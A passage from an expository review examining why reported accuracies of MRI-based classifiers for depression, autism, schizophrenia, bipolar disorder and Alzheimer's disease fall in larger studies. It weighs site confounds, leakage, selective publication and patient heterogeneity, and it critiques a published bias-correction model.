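They reproduced the two opposite trends with artificial data by changing only which people were easy to classify. Adding people with unusual backgrounds lowered accuracy when they were harder to classify and raised it when they were easier. A more varied sample therefore lowers accuracy only when the added people are harder to classify. That seems likely for people with mild or atypical illness, but it is not guaranteed when a study includes a wider range of ages or both sexes.

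The correlations are also less certain than they look, because the 252 training sets reused the same people many times. Correcting for age, sex and site with standard statistical methods weakened them only a little. In the autism archive, the correlation on groups held out of training weakened from −0.67 to −0.54 with one method and to −0.60 with another.

In depression, choosing more similar patients has not helped so far. *Predicting Antidepressant Treatment Response From Cortical Structure on MRI* (2025) combined six international cohorts to predict who would respond to treatment. Its models did not improve significantly when the researchers restricted them to more uniform subgroups, and they did about as well on unseen sites as on familiar ones. The researchers conclude that heterogeneity is not the main reason the prediction is difficult. But restricting the sample also left fewer people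 to train on, which could have hidden a modest benefit from similarity.

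## What accuracy remains when the same diagnosis is tested on thousands of people?

Chance, selective publication and leakage can raise accuracy much less when a study tests thousands of people, and less still when the organisers keep the test participants' diagnoses secret. For depression, most studies that come close to these conditions report accuracies between 50% and 65%, although many small studies had reported 80% or more. Accuracy falls less for autism and schizophrenia, and least for Alzheimer's disease. However, large datasets have their own faults, one of which can make a model that has learned nothing about a disease look moderately accurate.

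### Depression: a competition and a consortium

In 2018, about 170 people in 49 teams entered a public competition to recognise depression from structural MRI scans. The scans came from 2,240 people in two German studies, where trained interviewers had made the diagnoses. The teams' accuracies on a large independent test set ranged from 60% to 65%, according to *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression*. The paper's subsampling experiment used the same data.

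Even these modest scores may come partly from the way the two studies were combined. The Münster study contributed 724 patients and 285 controls, and the other contributed 582 patients and 649 controls. Like the program in the earlier example that recognised only the scanner, a program could call everybody in the Münster study depressed and everybody in the other study healthy. It would be right about 1,373 of the 2,240 people, or 61%. The entrants also knew which type of scanner had produced each scan. Their models may not have worked this way, and the test set may have had a different mix of people, but a score of 60% to 65% is weak evidence that the scans reveal depression.

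*Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* (Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2024) pooled structural brain measurements from 2,288 patients and 3,077 controls in 30 cohorts. The data came from ENIGMA, an international consortium whose research groups process their brain scans in the same way so that the results can be combined. The study described each brain by 152 numbers, such as the thickness and area of regions of the cortex, and tried eight kinds of model.

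They ran ten-fold cross-validation in two ways. First, they mixed the sites so that every fold contained people from all of them, which meant the models were tested on data from scanners already used in training. Then they kept each site whole, so the models were tested on people from sites not used in training. They also repeated each analysis after harmonisation with ComBat, a method that estimates each site's average and spread on every measure and adjusts the data so that the sites match.

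Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2025), in *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth*, followed the same plan with 7,012 people from 31 sites. They replaced the 152 numbers with the cortex's thickness, curvature and depth of folding at about 75,000 points. Their two models were a linear support vector machine and DenseNet, a deep neural network first trained on ordinary photographs. The table shows balanced accuracy for three models.

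| Model | Sites mixed | Sites mixed, harmonised | New sites | New sites, harmonised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved-boundary support vector machine, 5,365 people | 63.9% | 52.5% | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| Linear support vector machine, 7,012 people | 55.1% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 52.0% |
| DenseNet, 7,012 people | 57.8% | 56.1% | 51.2% | 50.8% |

All three models performed close to chance at new sites. Harmonisation removed nearly all of the accuracy that Belov and colleagues' models had achieved at familiar sites, although the researchers had expected it to improve their results.

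The likely reason is that the sites differed greatly in their share of patients. Patients made up 25% of the 1,229 people in the largest cohort and 61% of the 548 people in another, and four small cohorts had no controls. A program that recognised only the site could call everybody depressed wherever the share of patients was above average, and everybody healthy elsewhere. Based on the cohort sizes that Belov and colleagues list, its balanced accuracy would be 67%, compared with 64% for the best real model.

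Belov and colleagues tested this explanation by making the numbers of patients and controls equal at every site. Accuracy with mixed sites fell from 61% to 53%. They also trained a model to identify the site from the brain measures, and it performed far better than any model trained to recognise depression.

Site differences also created a misleading gap between patients who were taking antidepressants and those who weren't. With mixed sites, the models distinguished patients on antidepressants from controls with 72% accuracy, compared with 56% for patients not taking them. Accuracy for the patients on antidepressants fell to 53% after harmonisation, and it was only 56% at new sites without harmonisation. The original gap is therefore weak evidence that the drugs, or the severe illness that leads doctors to prescribe them, leave a visible trace in the brain.

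### Can pooling hide a real signal?

ComBat may remove signs of the disease as well as differences between sites, so a drop after harmonisation does not prove that the lost accuracy came from the sites. Belov and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues set ComBat to preserve differences due to age and sex, but preserving differences due to diagnosis would have required giving it the diagnoses of the people in the test set.

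A simple calculation suggests that over-correcting for differences between sites can explain only part of the fall in accuracy. Suppose a score recognises depression with 62% accuracy at every site, and two sites of equal size have 25% and 75% patients. Because patients score lower, making the two sites' averages equal shifts healthy people's scores by different amounts at each site. A single threshold for both sites would then be right 59% of the time. That is a loss of 3 points, whereas Belov and colleagues observed a loss of about 11.

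Harmonisation can also remove too little of the difference between datasets. In *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets* (2020), a program correctly identified which dataset a healthy person's brain volumes came from 69% of the time with the original measures and 42% of the time after ComBat. The remaining differences may explain why DenseNet still scored 56% with mixed sites after harmonisation, but 51% at new sites.

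Testing each site separately avoids the problem of unequal shares. When Belov and colleagues did this, the larger cohorts gave accuracies of 50% to 55%, and the smaller ones varied more widely, as expected by chance. Too little training data could still limit these single-site models, but combining past studies can add more variation than the larger sample makes up for, according to *Gray matter covariations in autism*.

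The consortium's 7,012 people may be too few for DenseNet. *Multimodal AI-based systems in major depressive disorder*, a 2026 review, puts the usual requirement for deep networks at tens of thousands of people, compared with tens or a few hundred for a support vector machine. But DenseNet learned to tell men from women in three single cohorts of roughly 400 to 700 people, and did so consistently better than the support vector machine. Because it could detect sex differences in these images with far less data, any sign of depression in them must be much fainter.

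### One cohort with a shared protocol

Another way to avoid site differences is to collect all the data under one plan. *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*, by Winter, Blanke and colleagues, used data from 856 patients and 945 controls at two sites, Marburg and Münster, which followed the same protocol and matched their scanner settings. Clinicians had diagnosed the patients in structured interviews.

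The team trained and tested 4 million models on structural scans, functional scans, scans of the brain's wiring, and a score for genetic risk of depression. They tuned them with nested cross-validation, using ten inner and ten outer folds. Average accuracies ranged from 48% to 62%. Among the brain-scan measures, connections between regions at rest gave the best results. Combining the types of scan did not improve the results.

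Winter and colleagues also tested more uniform groups, restricting the analysis to people with current symptoms, people with repeated episodes, one sex, or ages 24 to 28, but the best accuracy stayed at about 62%. The models' mistakes were linked to symptom severity, which suggests that dividing patients by severity could be useful. This partly supports the idea that small studies gain accuracy by recruiting very ill people, although accuracy did not improve when the sample was limited to people with current symptoms.

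Unreliable diagnoses could also lower accuracy. To estimate this effect, Winter and colleagues divided the correlation between predicted and actual diagnoses by the square root of the diagnosis's reliability, which they took from earlier research as 0.28. By this estimate, a balanced accuracy of 61.5% would rise to about 72% if every diagnosis were correct. Winter and colleagues concluded that performance would not improve substantially, but a gain of 10 points is not trivial. The gain is probably overestimated, since structured interviews should have a reliability above 0.28. Even so, 72% is below the 80% that small studies reported.

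An earlier analysis of almost the same people shows why the task is hard. *Quantifying Deviations of Brain Structure and Function in Major Depressive Disorder*, by Winter, Leenings and colleagues, reports that the best single measure from each type of scan explained at most 1.7% of the variation between people. That corresponds to a gap (d) of about 0.26 standard deviations between patients and controls, which gives an accuracy of 55% by the formula Φ(d/2). The measured accuracies were 54% to 56%, and the patients' and controls' distributions overlapped by 87% to 95%.

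Several of these large studies used overlapping cohorts, so their results are not fully independent. People from Marburg and Münster supplied the data for the 2018 competition, for both papers by Winter and colleagues, and for about 30% of the 2025 ENIGMA sample. The 2024 ENIGMA study did not include those cohorts, though, and its models did no better at new sites.

*Automated classification of depression from structural brain measures* (Stolicyn, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reported 75% accuracy in a small community sample and 54% in UK Biobank, a very large British health study. Part of the drop may come from differences in diagnosis, because clinical interviews identified current depression in the small sample, while UK Biobank participants reported their own depression.

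One exception is a multi-site study by Qin, cited by Belov and colleagues, that reached 81.5% accuracy using functional scans of people at rest. Winter and colleagues got at most 61.5% from the same kind of scan. Unequal shares of patients across the pooled sites or the choice of model could explain some of the 20-point gap. For structural scans, where several large studies agree, there is little doubt that 80% was far too high.

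### The autism competition

*Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages* reports that the accuracy of published autism models ranges from 60% to 90%, depending on sample size, validation method and brain features. Some small studies reported higher accuracy, including one with 50 autistic people and 42 controls that exceeded 95%, which would match the agreement between expert clinicians.

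The competition that Traut and colleagues organised was a stricter test. The 146 entrants had access to scans and diagnoses from 1,150 people, 549 of them autistic. They submitted their programs to a central server, which ran them on data from another 967 people that the entrants never saw. The ten best programs together reached the AUC of 0.80 described earlier. If the scores follow bell curves, that means about 72% accuracy at the best threshold with equal numbers of autistic and non-autistic people.

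During the competition, entrants could see their cross-validated scores on the public data, and those scores rose over the weeks without a comparable rise on the hidden data. Programs with a public AUC between 0.6 and 0.8 generally repeated that result on the hidden data, but those above 0.8 did not. The deep-learning entries overfitted most. This happened even though entrants knew that only the hidden data would decide the prizes, so teams that test their models only by cross-validation are probably at greater risk of overfitting.

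Most of the real improvement came from using a more detailed map of the brain. The organisers' example program divided the brain into 39 regions and had an AUC of 0.716. Using a map of 249 regions raised the AUC to 0.790, and the best single entry reached 0.799. The type of scan also mattered more than the algorithm. Functional scans alone gave 0.79, while structural scans alone gave 0.66. The large ENIGMA studies of depression used only structural scans, so a stronger signal could exist in other types of scan, although the functional results from Winter and colleagues give little reason to expect one.

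The organisers later found that 56 people from a Paris hospital were in both the hidden and the public data. After they removed the duplicates and recalculated the results, the order of the ten best entries stayed roughly the same. The programs did slightly better on the remaining people from that hospital, which was new to them, than on the rest of the hidden set.

After the competition, Traut and colleagues tested the combined model on 628 people from a separate European project, and the AUC fell to 0.72, or about 66% accuracy. They suspect that differences in IQ between the samples caused the drop. Sex may also have contributed. In the hidden data, 32% of the controls were female but only 12% of the autistic people were, so sex alone would give an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.54 in the European sample. Brain scans already contain information about a person's sex, which may be why adding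 age and sex to the scans had raised the AUC only from 0.79 to 0.80.

Traut and colleagues conclude that sample size limits accuracy in diagnosing autism more than differences between people do, because accuracy kept rising with sample size even though the sites had different recruitment policies. The accuracy found in any one large study may therefore not be the highest achievable.

### Where accuracy survives

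Small studies of schizophrenia have reported very high accuracy. *Towards a brain‐based predictome of mental illness* describes one that reached 100% with ten patients and ten controls under leave-one-out cross-validation. Accuracy is lower in the large studies, but it does not fall as sharply as it does for depression. Saidi and colleagues list an accuracy of 80% for a 2019 study of 1,100 people. That study used functional scans from several hospitals, and its model was 83% accurate with the sites mixed and 80% accurate at sites left out of training.

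Structural scans give somewhat lower accuracy, up to 76% in the multi-site analysis mentioned earlier and around 60% or less in most of Vieira and colleagues' tests on first-episode patients.

Accuracy for bipolar disorder falls between that for schizophrenia and that for depression. *Using structural MRI to identify bipolar disorders* reports an ENIGMA analysis of 853 patients and 2,167 controls from 13 cohorts. Accuracy was 65% with the data pooled and 59% when the model was tested on each site after training on the others. Calling everybody healthy would have been 72% accurate because controls outnumbered patients, but the pooled AUC of 0.71 shows that the model separated the groups better than chance. Accuracy at single sites ranged from 45% to 81% and was not distinguishable from chance in a meta-analysis of the 13 results. The model was more likely to be right about patients taking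 anticonvulsants, so it may partly have detected the treatment.

Accuracy remains highest for Alzheimer's disease. Saidi and colleagues list a 2022 study with a sample size of 85,721 and an accuracy of 91%, but the test of Alzheimer's diagnosis was much smaller. The team first trained a network on 85,721 brain scans to recognise a person's sex, then retrained it on about 6,900 scans from an Alzheimer's archive. The 91% is its accuracy on scans from sites left out of the retraining. On three outside datasets, its accuracy was between 91% and 95%.

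| Diagnosis | Scans | Size of the main test | Familiar sites | New sites or studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Structural | About 6,900 scans | – | 91% |
| Schizophrenia | Functional | 1,100 people | 83% | 80% |
| Autism | Functional and structural | 967 people | About 72% | About 66% |
| Bipolar disorder | Structural | 3,020 people | 65% | 59% |
| Depression | Structural | 5,365 people | 64% | 51% |

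The autism figures are converted from the AUC, and some of the 967 people in that test came from a new hospital. The rows also use different kinds of scan, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the order roughly follows how much each disease changes the brain, with Alzheimer's disease at the top. According to *What we learn about bipolar disorder from large‐scale neuroimaging*, differences in the cortex are larger and more widespread in schizophrenia than in bipolar disorder or depression.

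### How many models face outside patients?

Most published models are never externally validated, meaning tested on people from a different source than the data used to build them. The 2026 review of depression models covers 21 studies that distinguished patients from healthy people. The highest accuracies came from combining several kinds of MRI, but the review cautions that the lack of fully independent tests could mean the models were overfitted.

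A 2018 model by Yang and colleagues was 75% accurate on its training set, but its specificity was 32% on an independent cohort, so it labelled about two in three healthy people as depressed. Specificity covers only healthy people, so the drop in accuracy also depends on how many patients the model correctly identified. Whatever that number was, a model with so many false alarms would be useless for screening.

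There is even less evidence of this kind for ADHD. Walle and Bargshady cite an earlier review of ADHD prediction models in which 7% had been externally validated and 67% had a high risk of bias. Even a large sample cannot show how a model will perform at another clinic if it comes from a single source.

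## Can the true accuracy be estimated from the published results?

If small studies inflate accuracy by a predictable amount, a reader could subtract the inflation to estimate how well a field's models really work. Saidi and colleagues developed a method for doing this and applied it to seven sets of published results on brain disorders. They describe how a learning curve, overfitting, chance and selective publication would combine to produce the published accuracies, then search for the learning curve that best reproduces them.

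### How the model produces a fall in accuracy

Suppose a team builds a classifier with data from n people. Saidi and colleagues assume that its measured accuracy is

A + αn^β + ζ/√n + noise.

The first two terms are the learning curve described earlier, which rises towards the limit A. The term ζ/√n is the inflation from overfitting. It has the same form as the bias from test-set reuse, √(t/n), with the number of reuses t included in the constant ζ. The noise is normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation c/√n. The team publishes only if its result exceeds a cut-off that falls as n grows.

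By the formula for the mean of a truncated bell curve, the published accuracies at sample size n average

A + αn^β + ζ/√n + ψ × c/√n.

Here ψ is φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)), and a is the distance from the unfiltered average to the cut-off, in standard deviations. One of the simulated examples in the paper has A = 0.75, α = −0.75, β = −0.57, ζ = 0.85 and c = 0.4. If teams publish the better half of their results at every sample size, ψ is 0.8, and the terms add up as follows:

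| Sample size | True accuracy | Overfitting | Selection | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61.4% | +19.0 | +7.1 | 87.5% |
| 100 | 69.6% | +8.5 | +3.2 | 81.3% |
| 1,000 | 73.5% | +2.7 | +1.0 | 77.2% |

The published average falls by 10 points while the classifiers themselves improve by 12.

### Working backwards

A reader of the published studies sees only the last column and has to estimate the others. Saidi and colleagues first estimate the cut-off at each sample size as the lowest published accuracy among studies of that size and the neighbouring one, reasoning that anything lower would not have been published.

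They then look for the values of A, α, β, ζ and c that best match the mean and the variance of the published accuracies at each sample size. The variance is useful because selection also narrows the spread of results. If teams publish only the better half, the standard deviation is 60% of what chance alone would give. The formula for the published variance is

(c²/n) × (1 + aψ − ψ²).

The fit adds up the squared mismatches in the means and, separately, in the variances. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidate solutions, searches for parameters that make both totals small. Saidi and colleagues choose one of the best compromises between the two totals by its mismatch in the means. To get a 95% interval, they repeat the procedure on 10,000 random resamples of the published studies.

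The limits on the search matter a great deal. A must lie between 50% and 100%, α between −2 and −0.5, β between −1 and 0, ζ between 0 and 1, and c between 0 and 0.5.

### Two tests on artificial studies

In their first experiment, Saidi and colleagues generated results from their own equation. They drew 100 accuracies at each of several sample sizes from 20 to 1,000, then deleted those below a cut-off that was not given to the fitting procedure. They did this for seven sets of parameters, with limits from 60% to 90%, and the recovered learning curves agreed closely with the true ones. This shows that the fitting works when the equation is right, but not that the equation describes real research.

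The second experiment is more demanding because the accuracies came from actual classifiers. Saidi and colleagues simulated people with ten features each. The diagnosis depended on two features in one problem and on a curved function of five in the other. Twenty imaginary teams selected features using everybody's data, trained on 70% of the people, tested on the other 30% and published only results above a cut-off. The recovered curves again came close to the true ones, which the researchers obtained by training without leakage or selection and averaging over 100 repetitions.

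The equation therefore still works under one kind of leakage that was not used to build it. However, choosing among ten features is a mild form of this leakage, since brain-imaging teams often choose among thousands. All the simulated people also came from one population, so neither experiment could show what happens when larger studies recruit different patients.

Saidi and colleagues also prove that, given enough published results at every sample size, a reader can recover the mean and variance of all the results, including the unpublished ones, without knowing the cut-off. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many published results, and more are needed when teams publish a smaller share of their studies.

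The proof has a gap that matters for diagnosis, because the mean it recovers still includes overfitting. Overfitting can be separated from learning only if their terms have different shapes. If β is exactly −0.5, the terms merge into (α + ζ)/√n, so only the sum of α and ζ can be estimated. The unfiltered results average A at every sample size when α = −0.5 and ζ = 0.5, and also when α = −1 and ζ = 1. But with 25 people, the true accuracy is 10 points below A in the first case and 20 points below in the second.

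The proof requires β to stay away from −0.5, but Saidi and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that they don't enforce this when fitting. The merging of the two terms distorts the limit A less than the accuracy at small sample sizes, because both terms vanish as n grows. The limits are therefore more reliable than the curves leading up to them.

### Estimated limits for seven sets of studies

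In their third experiment, Saidi and colleagues used published accuracies from Arbabshirani's survey of brain imaging, Vabalas and colleagues' survey of autism, and three reviews of speech analysis. All the studies distinguished patients from healthy people.

| Diagnosis | Data | Estimated limit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Brain imaging | 88% | 84–96% |
| Alzheimer's disease | Speech | 79% | 75–83% |
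| Other cognitive impairment | Speech | 76% | 71–86% |
| Schizophrenia | Brain imaging | 73% | 70–81% |
| Autism | Brain imaging | 87% | 80–93% |
| Autism | All types | 72% | 65–77% |
| ADHD | Brain imaging | 59% | 50–68% |

For Alzheimer's disease, the vast majority of individual results lay above the upper band of the corrected curve, and Saidi and colleagues classify these as overoptimistic. To check the limits, they looked for large studies published after the surveys and found one for each of three imaging rows. The large Alzheimer's study reported 91% accuracy, which falls within the estimated interval, but this is not a strict test because the interval is 12 percentage points wide.

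The interval for schizophrenia, 70% to 81%, agrees less well with reported results. Yan, Calhoun and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating schizophrenia using recurrent neural network applied on time courses*, reported the 80% accuracy at new sites mentioned earlier, which is just inside the interval, and 83% with the sites mixed, which is outside it. Another multi-site study, *Consistent brain structural abnormalities and multisite individualised classification of schizophrenia*, tested its models on eight sites in the same leave-one-out way and reported accuracies from 77% to 86%.

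This may only show that the limit of 73% is too low for samples like the one Yan and colleagues recruited at seven Chinese sites, which was unusually uniform for its size. Every participant was right-handed, Han Chinese and aged 18 to 45, all sites used the same recruitment criterion, and the same experts set up the scanning protocols. Accuracy reached at most 76% in the more varied structural samples mentioned earlier. The right limit seems to depend on who takes part and which scans the team uses, so a single figure for all schizophrenia studies can be too low for some and too high for others.

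### The autism estimate

For autism, the corrected limit is 87%, while the later study of 1,026 people reported 75%. Saidi and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the later study's classifier could be improved. That is possible, since accuracy for autism was still rising with sample size in the large datasets. But there are several reasons to think the correction is too small.

The later study, *Deep Learning Approach for Classification and Interpretation of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, reported 75% accuracy on the public ABIDE archive, a new record for that dataset. The earlier results it lists on the same data range from 70.2% to 74.5%, so several teams with different algorithms had reached similar accuracy. The organisers of the autism competition projected an AUC of 0.83 with 10,000 people, which corresponds to about 75% accuracy if the scores follow bell curves. A further gain of 12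 points seems unlikely.

The method also gives inconsistent estimates. Applied to Vabalas and colleagues' autism survey, three-quarters of which was brain imaging, it gives a limit of 72%, and the two intervals for autism don't overlap. The later study is 12 points below the achievable accuracy by one estimate and 3 points above it by the other.

The imaging estimate is based on only 17 studies, whose plain average is also 87%. Four had more than 200 people, and they reported 70%, 77%, 90% and 91%. The 90% came from the largest, with 640 people. Saidi and colleagues assume that overfitting fades with sample size, so a high accuracy from a study that large raises the estimated limit. If the accuracy was high because of a fault that doesn't fade, the equation can't correct it. They acknowledge this in the journal version, with the example of a proxy variable, a feature that stands in for the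 diagnosis.

### What the limits on the parameters do

The limit on ζ caps the overfitting term at 10 points with 100 people and 3 points with 1,000. According to the formula given earlier, selecting the ten best of 3,486 uninformative features on the whole dataset can inflate accuracy by 33 points with 100 people and by 12 with 1,000. The inflation is smaller when the scans contain a real signal, but it could easily exceed the limit in a field where this mistake is common, and the estimated accuracy would then be too high.

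ζ is also the same for every team in a field, which means that each is assumed to have reused its test data equally often. Large public archives probably see more reuse than a clinic's own 40 scans, because dozens of teams work on them and read one another's papers. Overfitting in large studies would then be worse than the equation allows.

The limit on c causes a similar problem. A value of 0.5 corresponds to the standard error of coin tosses, 0.5/√n, when a team tests all n people. A team that tests only 30% of them, as in the second experiment, has a standard error of about 0.73/√n at 80% accuracy. Errors in leave-one-out cross-validation are also 1.3 to 1.5 times larger than the simple formula gives. If the true noise is larger than the fit permits, the correction for selective publication will be too small.

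Individual results can fit the equation badly. For ADHD, the estimated limit is 59%, but the largest of the 20 studies, with 1,177 people, reported 90%. At that sample size, the equation allows at most 3 points of overfitting and a standard deviation of 1.5 points for noise. The result is therefore almost 20 standard deviations too high, and no publication cut-off could produce it. The second-largest study, with 929 people, reported 54%.

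The most important restrictions are on α and β. Neither can be positive, so the underlying learning curve can't fall, and α must be at least 0.5 in magnitude, so the curve has to climb noticeably unless it stays close to 50%. The model has no term for a change in the patients, so if published accuracy falls with sample size, the fit has to attribute the fall to overfitting and selection.

In the earlier example of three teams that study different patients and measure accuracy honestly, the fit would treat the smallest team's 82.5% as inflated, although it is correct for that team's patients. The equation assumes that bias explains the pattern, so a good fit doesn't support bias over heterogeneity. The intervals don't reflect this uncertainty either, because every resample of the studies is fitted with the same equation. They show only how much the estimated limit depends on which studies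 the surveys included.

### Few studies at each sample size

The proof needs many results at every sample size, and real surveys don't have them. The 31 Alzheimer's studies have 25 different sample sizes, 20 of which occur only once. Variance can't be estimated from a single result, so at those 20 sizes it can't help separate selection from chance. If the fit treats the variance there as zero, it will also underestimate the noise.

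The estimated cut-offs are equally fragile. In the autism set, the studies with 27 and 30 people both reported 96% accuracy, so the method puts the publication cut-off for those sample sizes at 96%. This implies that a 30-person study with 95% accuracy would have gone unpublished. Real cut-offs are unlikely to be so strict or to vary so much between similar sample sizes.

One study with low accuracy can shift a cut-off in the other direction. If a small study with 62% accuracy is published, the estimated cut-off at that size drops to 62%, and the correction for selection almost disappears. Saidi and colleagues deal with this by fitting a line below which about a tenth of the studies fall and removing those studies as outliers. They explain that real publication decisions are less clear-cut than in their model, and leave a gradual cut-off for future work.

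Removing low results raises the cut-off, which strengthens the correction, but it also raises the average that the correction starts from. In the autism set, the lowest accuracy was 70%, from a study of 280 people. If the rule removed that study, it discarded one of the few large studies and probably one of the more realistic results.

A cut-off also doesn't account for teams that keep working on a poor result. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe researchers with high expectations who assume they have made a mistake when a model does badly and adjust it until it does better, but tend not to look for errors when it does well. These adjustments raise low results instead of removing them, so results pile up just above a threshold, as White and colleagues found for the AUC, a pattern that a truncated bell curve doesn't have.

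### Simpler corrections from meta-analysis

Meta-analysts have corrected treatment studies for small-study effects for decades, mostly with two kinds of method. A selection model assigns each possible result a probability of publication, often one that jumps when the p-value falls below 0.05, and estimates what the results would look like if every study had been published. Saidi and colleagues' cut-off is an extreme version, in which the probability jumps from zero to one. The other method fits a line to the results plotted against their standard errors and takes its value at a standard error of zero, which represents an infinitely large study.

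Selection models based on p-values suit diagnostic accuracy poorly. An accuracy of 90% in 40 people is five standard errors above chance, so it would pass a filter for significance, and correcting for that filter would change almost nothing. The same difficulty applies to the method in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism* (van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek, 2026). The paper collects results from medicine, economics, psychology and other fields, expresses each as an estimate divided by its standard error, and adjusts for publication bias to judge whether an effect has the right direction and is likely to replicate. Hardly anybody doubts that classifiers for Alzheimer's disease beat chance, and the dispute is over how much they beat it by.

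The line is easier to adapt. Vieira and colleagues plotted the log diagnostic odds ratios of the structural MRI studies of psychosis against 1/√ESS, where ESS is the effective sample size, as in the Deeks test. They found significant funnel-plot asymmetry. For accuracy, 1/√n is a better choice than the standard error because four of the Alzheimer's studies reported 100% accuracy. Their standard errors would be zero, so these studies of 31 to 60 people would be treated as infinitely precise.

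The table compares the limits from Saidi and colleagues with the results of fitting a straight line against 1/√n to the studies they list, weighting each study equally.

| Diagnosis (brain imaging) | Studies | Plain average | Line at infinite n | Saidi and colleagues | Later large study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 31 | 90% | 80% (73–86%) | 88% (84–96%) | 91% |
| Autism | 17 | 87% | 79% (67–91%) | 87% (80–93%) | 75% |
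| ADHD | 20 | 76% | 66% (57–76%) | 59% (50–68%) | – |

The line does better for autism and much worse for Alzheimer's disease, where it falls 11 points short of the large study. One reason is that it ignores how classifiers improve with more data. It implies that the 84% average of the eight Alzheimer's studies with more than 200 people is still slightly inflated, but their classifiers may have needed more data. Saidi and colleagues' method allows for this, which is its main advantage over a line.

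Allowing for learning also requires extrapolating beyond the sample sizes in the survey. The largest Alzheimer's study had 448 people. With α = −0.5 and β = −0.3, both within the permitted ranges, accuracy at that size would still be 8 percentage points below its limit. The 88% estimate is therefore partly a prediction for classifiers trained on far more people than any in the survey.

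## How can the explanations be told apart?

All three explanations predict that accuracy falls as studies get larger, so another scatter plot of published results can't tell them apart. They predict different results for other tests, such as repeating a small study's analysis without leakage or trying its model on new patients. A hypothetical field with exact numbers shows which tests can tell them apart.

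### An invented field

Suppose many studies of 50 people report an average accuracy of 80% for some disorder, while studies of 500 people report 65%, which is the correct figure for the whole mixed population of patients. Each explanation gives a different reason for the 15-point gap.

If chance and selective publication are the cause, every small study tested a model with a true accuracy of 65%, and only results that were high by chance were published. The standard error with 50 people is 6.7 points. For the published results to average 80%, a study would have needed an accuracy of about 77% or more to be published, and only one in 30 would reach that. Leave-one-out cross-validation has larger errors, about 9 points, so one study in eight could be published and the average would still be 80%.

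If leakage is the cause, the small studies' models are also at most 65% accurate on new people, and faulty methods raised their reported accuracy by an average of 15 points. If only half of the small studies used such methods, those studies must have reported 95% on average.

If patient differences are the cause, the 80% accuracy reported in small studies is correct. Each small study recruited similar patients, and its model classifies such patients correctly 80% of the time. Accuracy drops to 65% when a large study mixes many kinds of patient.

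The table shows what each explanation predicts if no other applies. The 65% entries are upper limits wherever a model trains on only 50 people, because such a model is usually a little less accurate than one trained on 500.

| Test | Chance and selective publication | Overfitting and leakage | More varied patients in large studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower edge of the scatter plot at n = 50 | Sharp, at about 76% | Not sharp, and as low as 52% if some studies avoided leakage | Not sharp, at about 69% |
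| Standard deviation of published results at n = 50 | 2–4 points | About 16 points if half the studies leak | 6 points or more |
| Random draws of 50 from the large cohort, analysed without leakage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| The same draws, analysed with the small studies' own methods | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| Draws of 50 from one narrow patient group, without leakage | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Small studies' data reanalysed without leakage | 80% | 65% | 80% |
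| Small studies' models tested on new patients from the same clinic | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Small studies' models tested on patients from other clinics | 65% | 65% | About 57% |
| Small preregistered studies, all published | 65% | 80% if the planned analysis leaks | 80% |
| Competition with a large, mixed, hidden test set | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Two of these tests are enough to identify a single cause. Researchers would first reanalyse the small datasets without leakage. If average accuracy fell to 65%, leakage would be the cause. If it stayed at 80%, they would test the models on new patients from the same clinics. Accuracy of 65% on the new patients would mean the original results were high by chance, and 80% would mean the clinics' patients were easier to recognise.

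In real fields, the causes probably act together, and the same two tests can estimate how much each contributes to the gap. Suppose the average falls from 80% to 73% after the reanalysis and to 69% on new patients from the same clinics. Leakage would account for 7 of the 15 points, luck for 4 and patient differences for the remaining 4. These shares would be rough. If 30 clinics each tested 50 new people, the average would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so the share for patient differences could be anywhere from about 2 to 6 points.

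The lower edge and the spread of the scatter plot are the easiest evidence to get because they need only published numbers, but they are also the weakest. A gradual publication filter leaves no sharp edge, and small studies differ in many ways that could widen their spread. In first-episode psychosis, for example, Vieira and colleagues list published accuracies from 51% to 86%. This range is evidence against a strict filter but doesn't show why some teams did so much better than others.

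Competition results are the least useful for telling the explanations apart, because the depression and autism competitions used large samples pooled from several sources, where all three explanations predict low accuracy. Their results show that 80% accuracy is too high an estimate for a mixed population of people with depression, but not why small studies reported it. A set of small preregistered studies would be more useful if every result were published. The surveys of psychiatric brain imaging described so far have no such set to draw on.

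### Drawing small samples from a large cohort

Drawing small random samples from a large cohort shows how much chance can change a small study's accuracy. In the invented field, draws of 50 people average 65% or a little less, with a standard deviation of about 7 points, whichever explanation is right. Flint and colleagues ran this test for depression and found the wide spread expected from chance. But a random draw contains the same mixture of patients as its cohort. It won't resemble a clinic that recruits only young men in their first episode, so a low average from random draws can't rule out patient differences as an explanation.

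Researchers can learn more from random samples by analysing each one twice, with and without the suspected fault. Rosenblatt and colleagues did this with their samples of 400 children. Both analyses used the same children, so neither luck nor patient differences can explain the higher correlations that came from choosing features using the whole sample.

To test for patient differences, researchers have to draw small samples from a narrow group, such as patients of one sex with similar symptoms and length of illness. They also have to choose the group before seeing any results. If a team in the invented field tried 20 narrow groups of 50 people, all equally hard to classify, the highest accuracy would still be about 78% by luck.

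The cohort also has to be very large. A cohort of 500 has about 250 patients, so a group that makes up a tenth of them has 25. With matched controls, that gives one sample of 50, and a single accuracy result with a standard error of 7 points is weak evidence. In a cohort of 5,000, the same group would have 250 patients, and the standard error would be about 2 points.

Benkarim and colleagues came close to this test with their ten groups of people from the autism archive, sorted by age, sex and scanning site. In one experiment, they trained models on two to eight of these groups, using either neighbouring groups, which contained similar people, or groups spread across the whole range.

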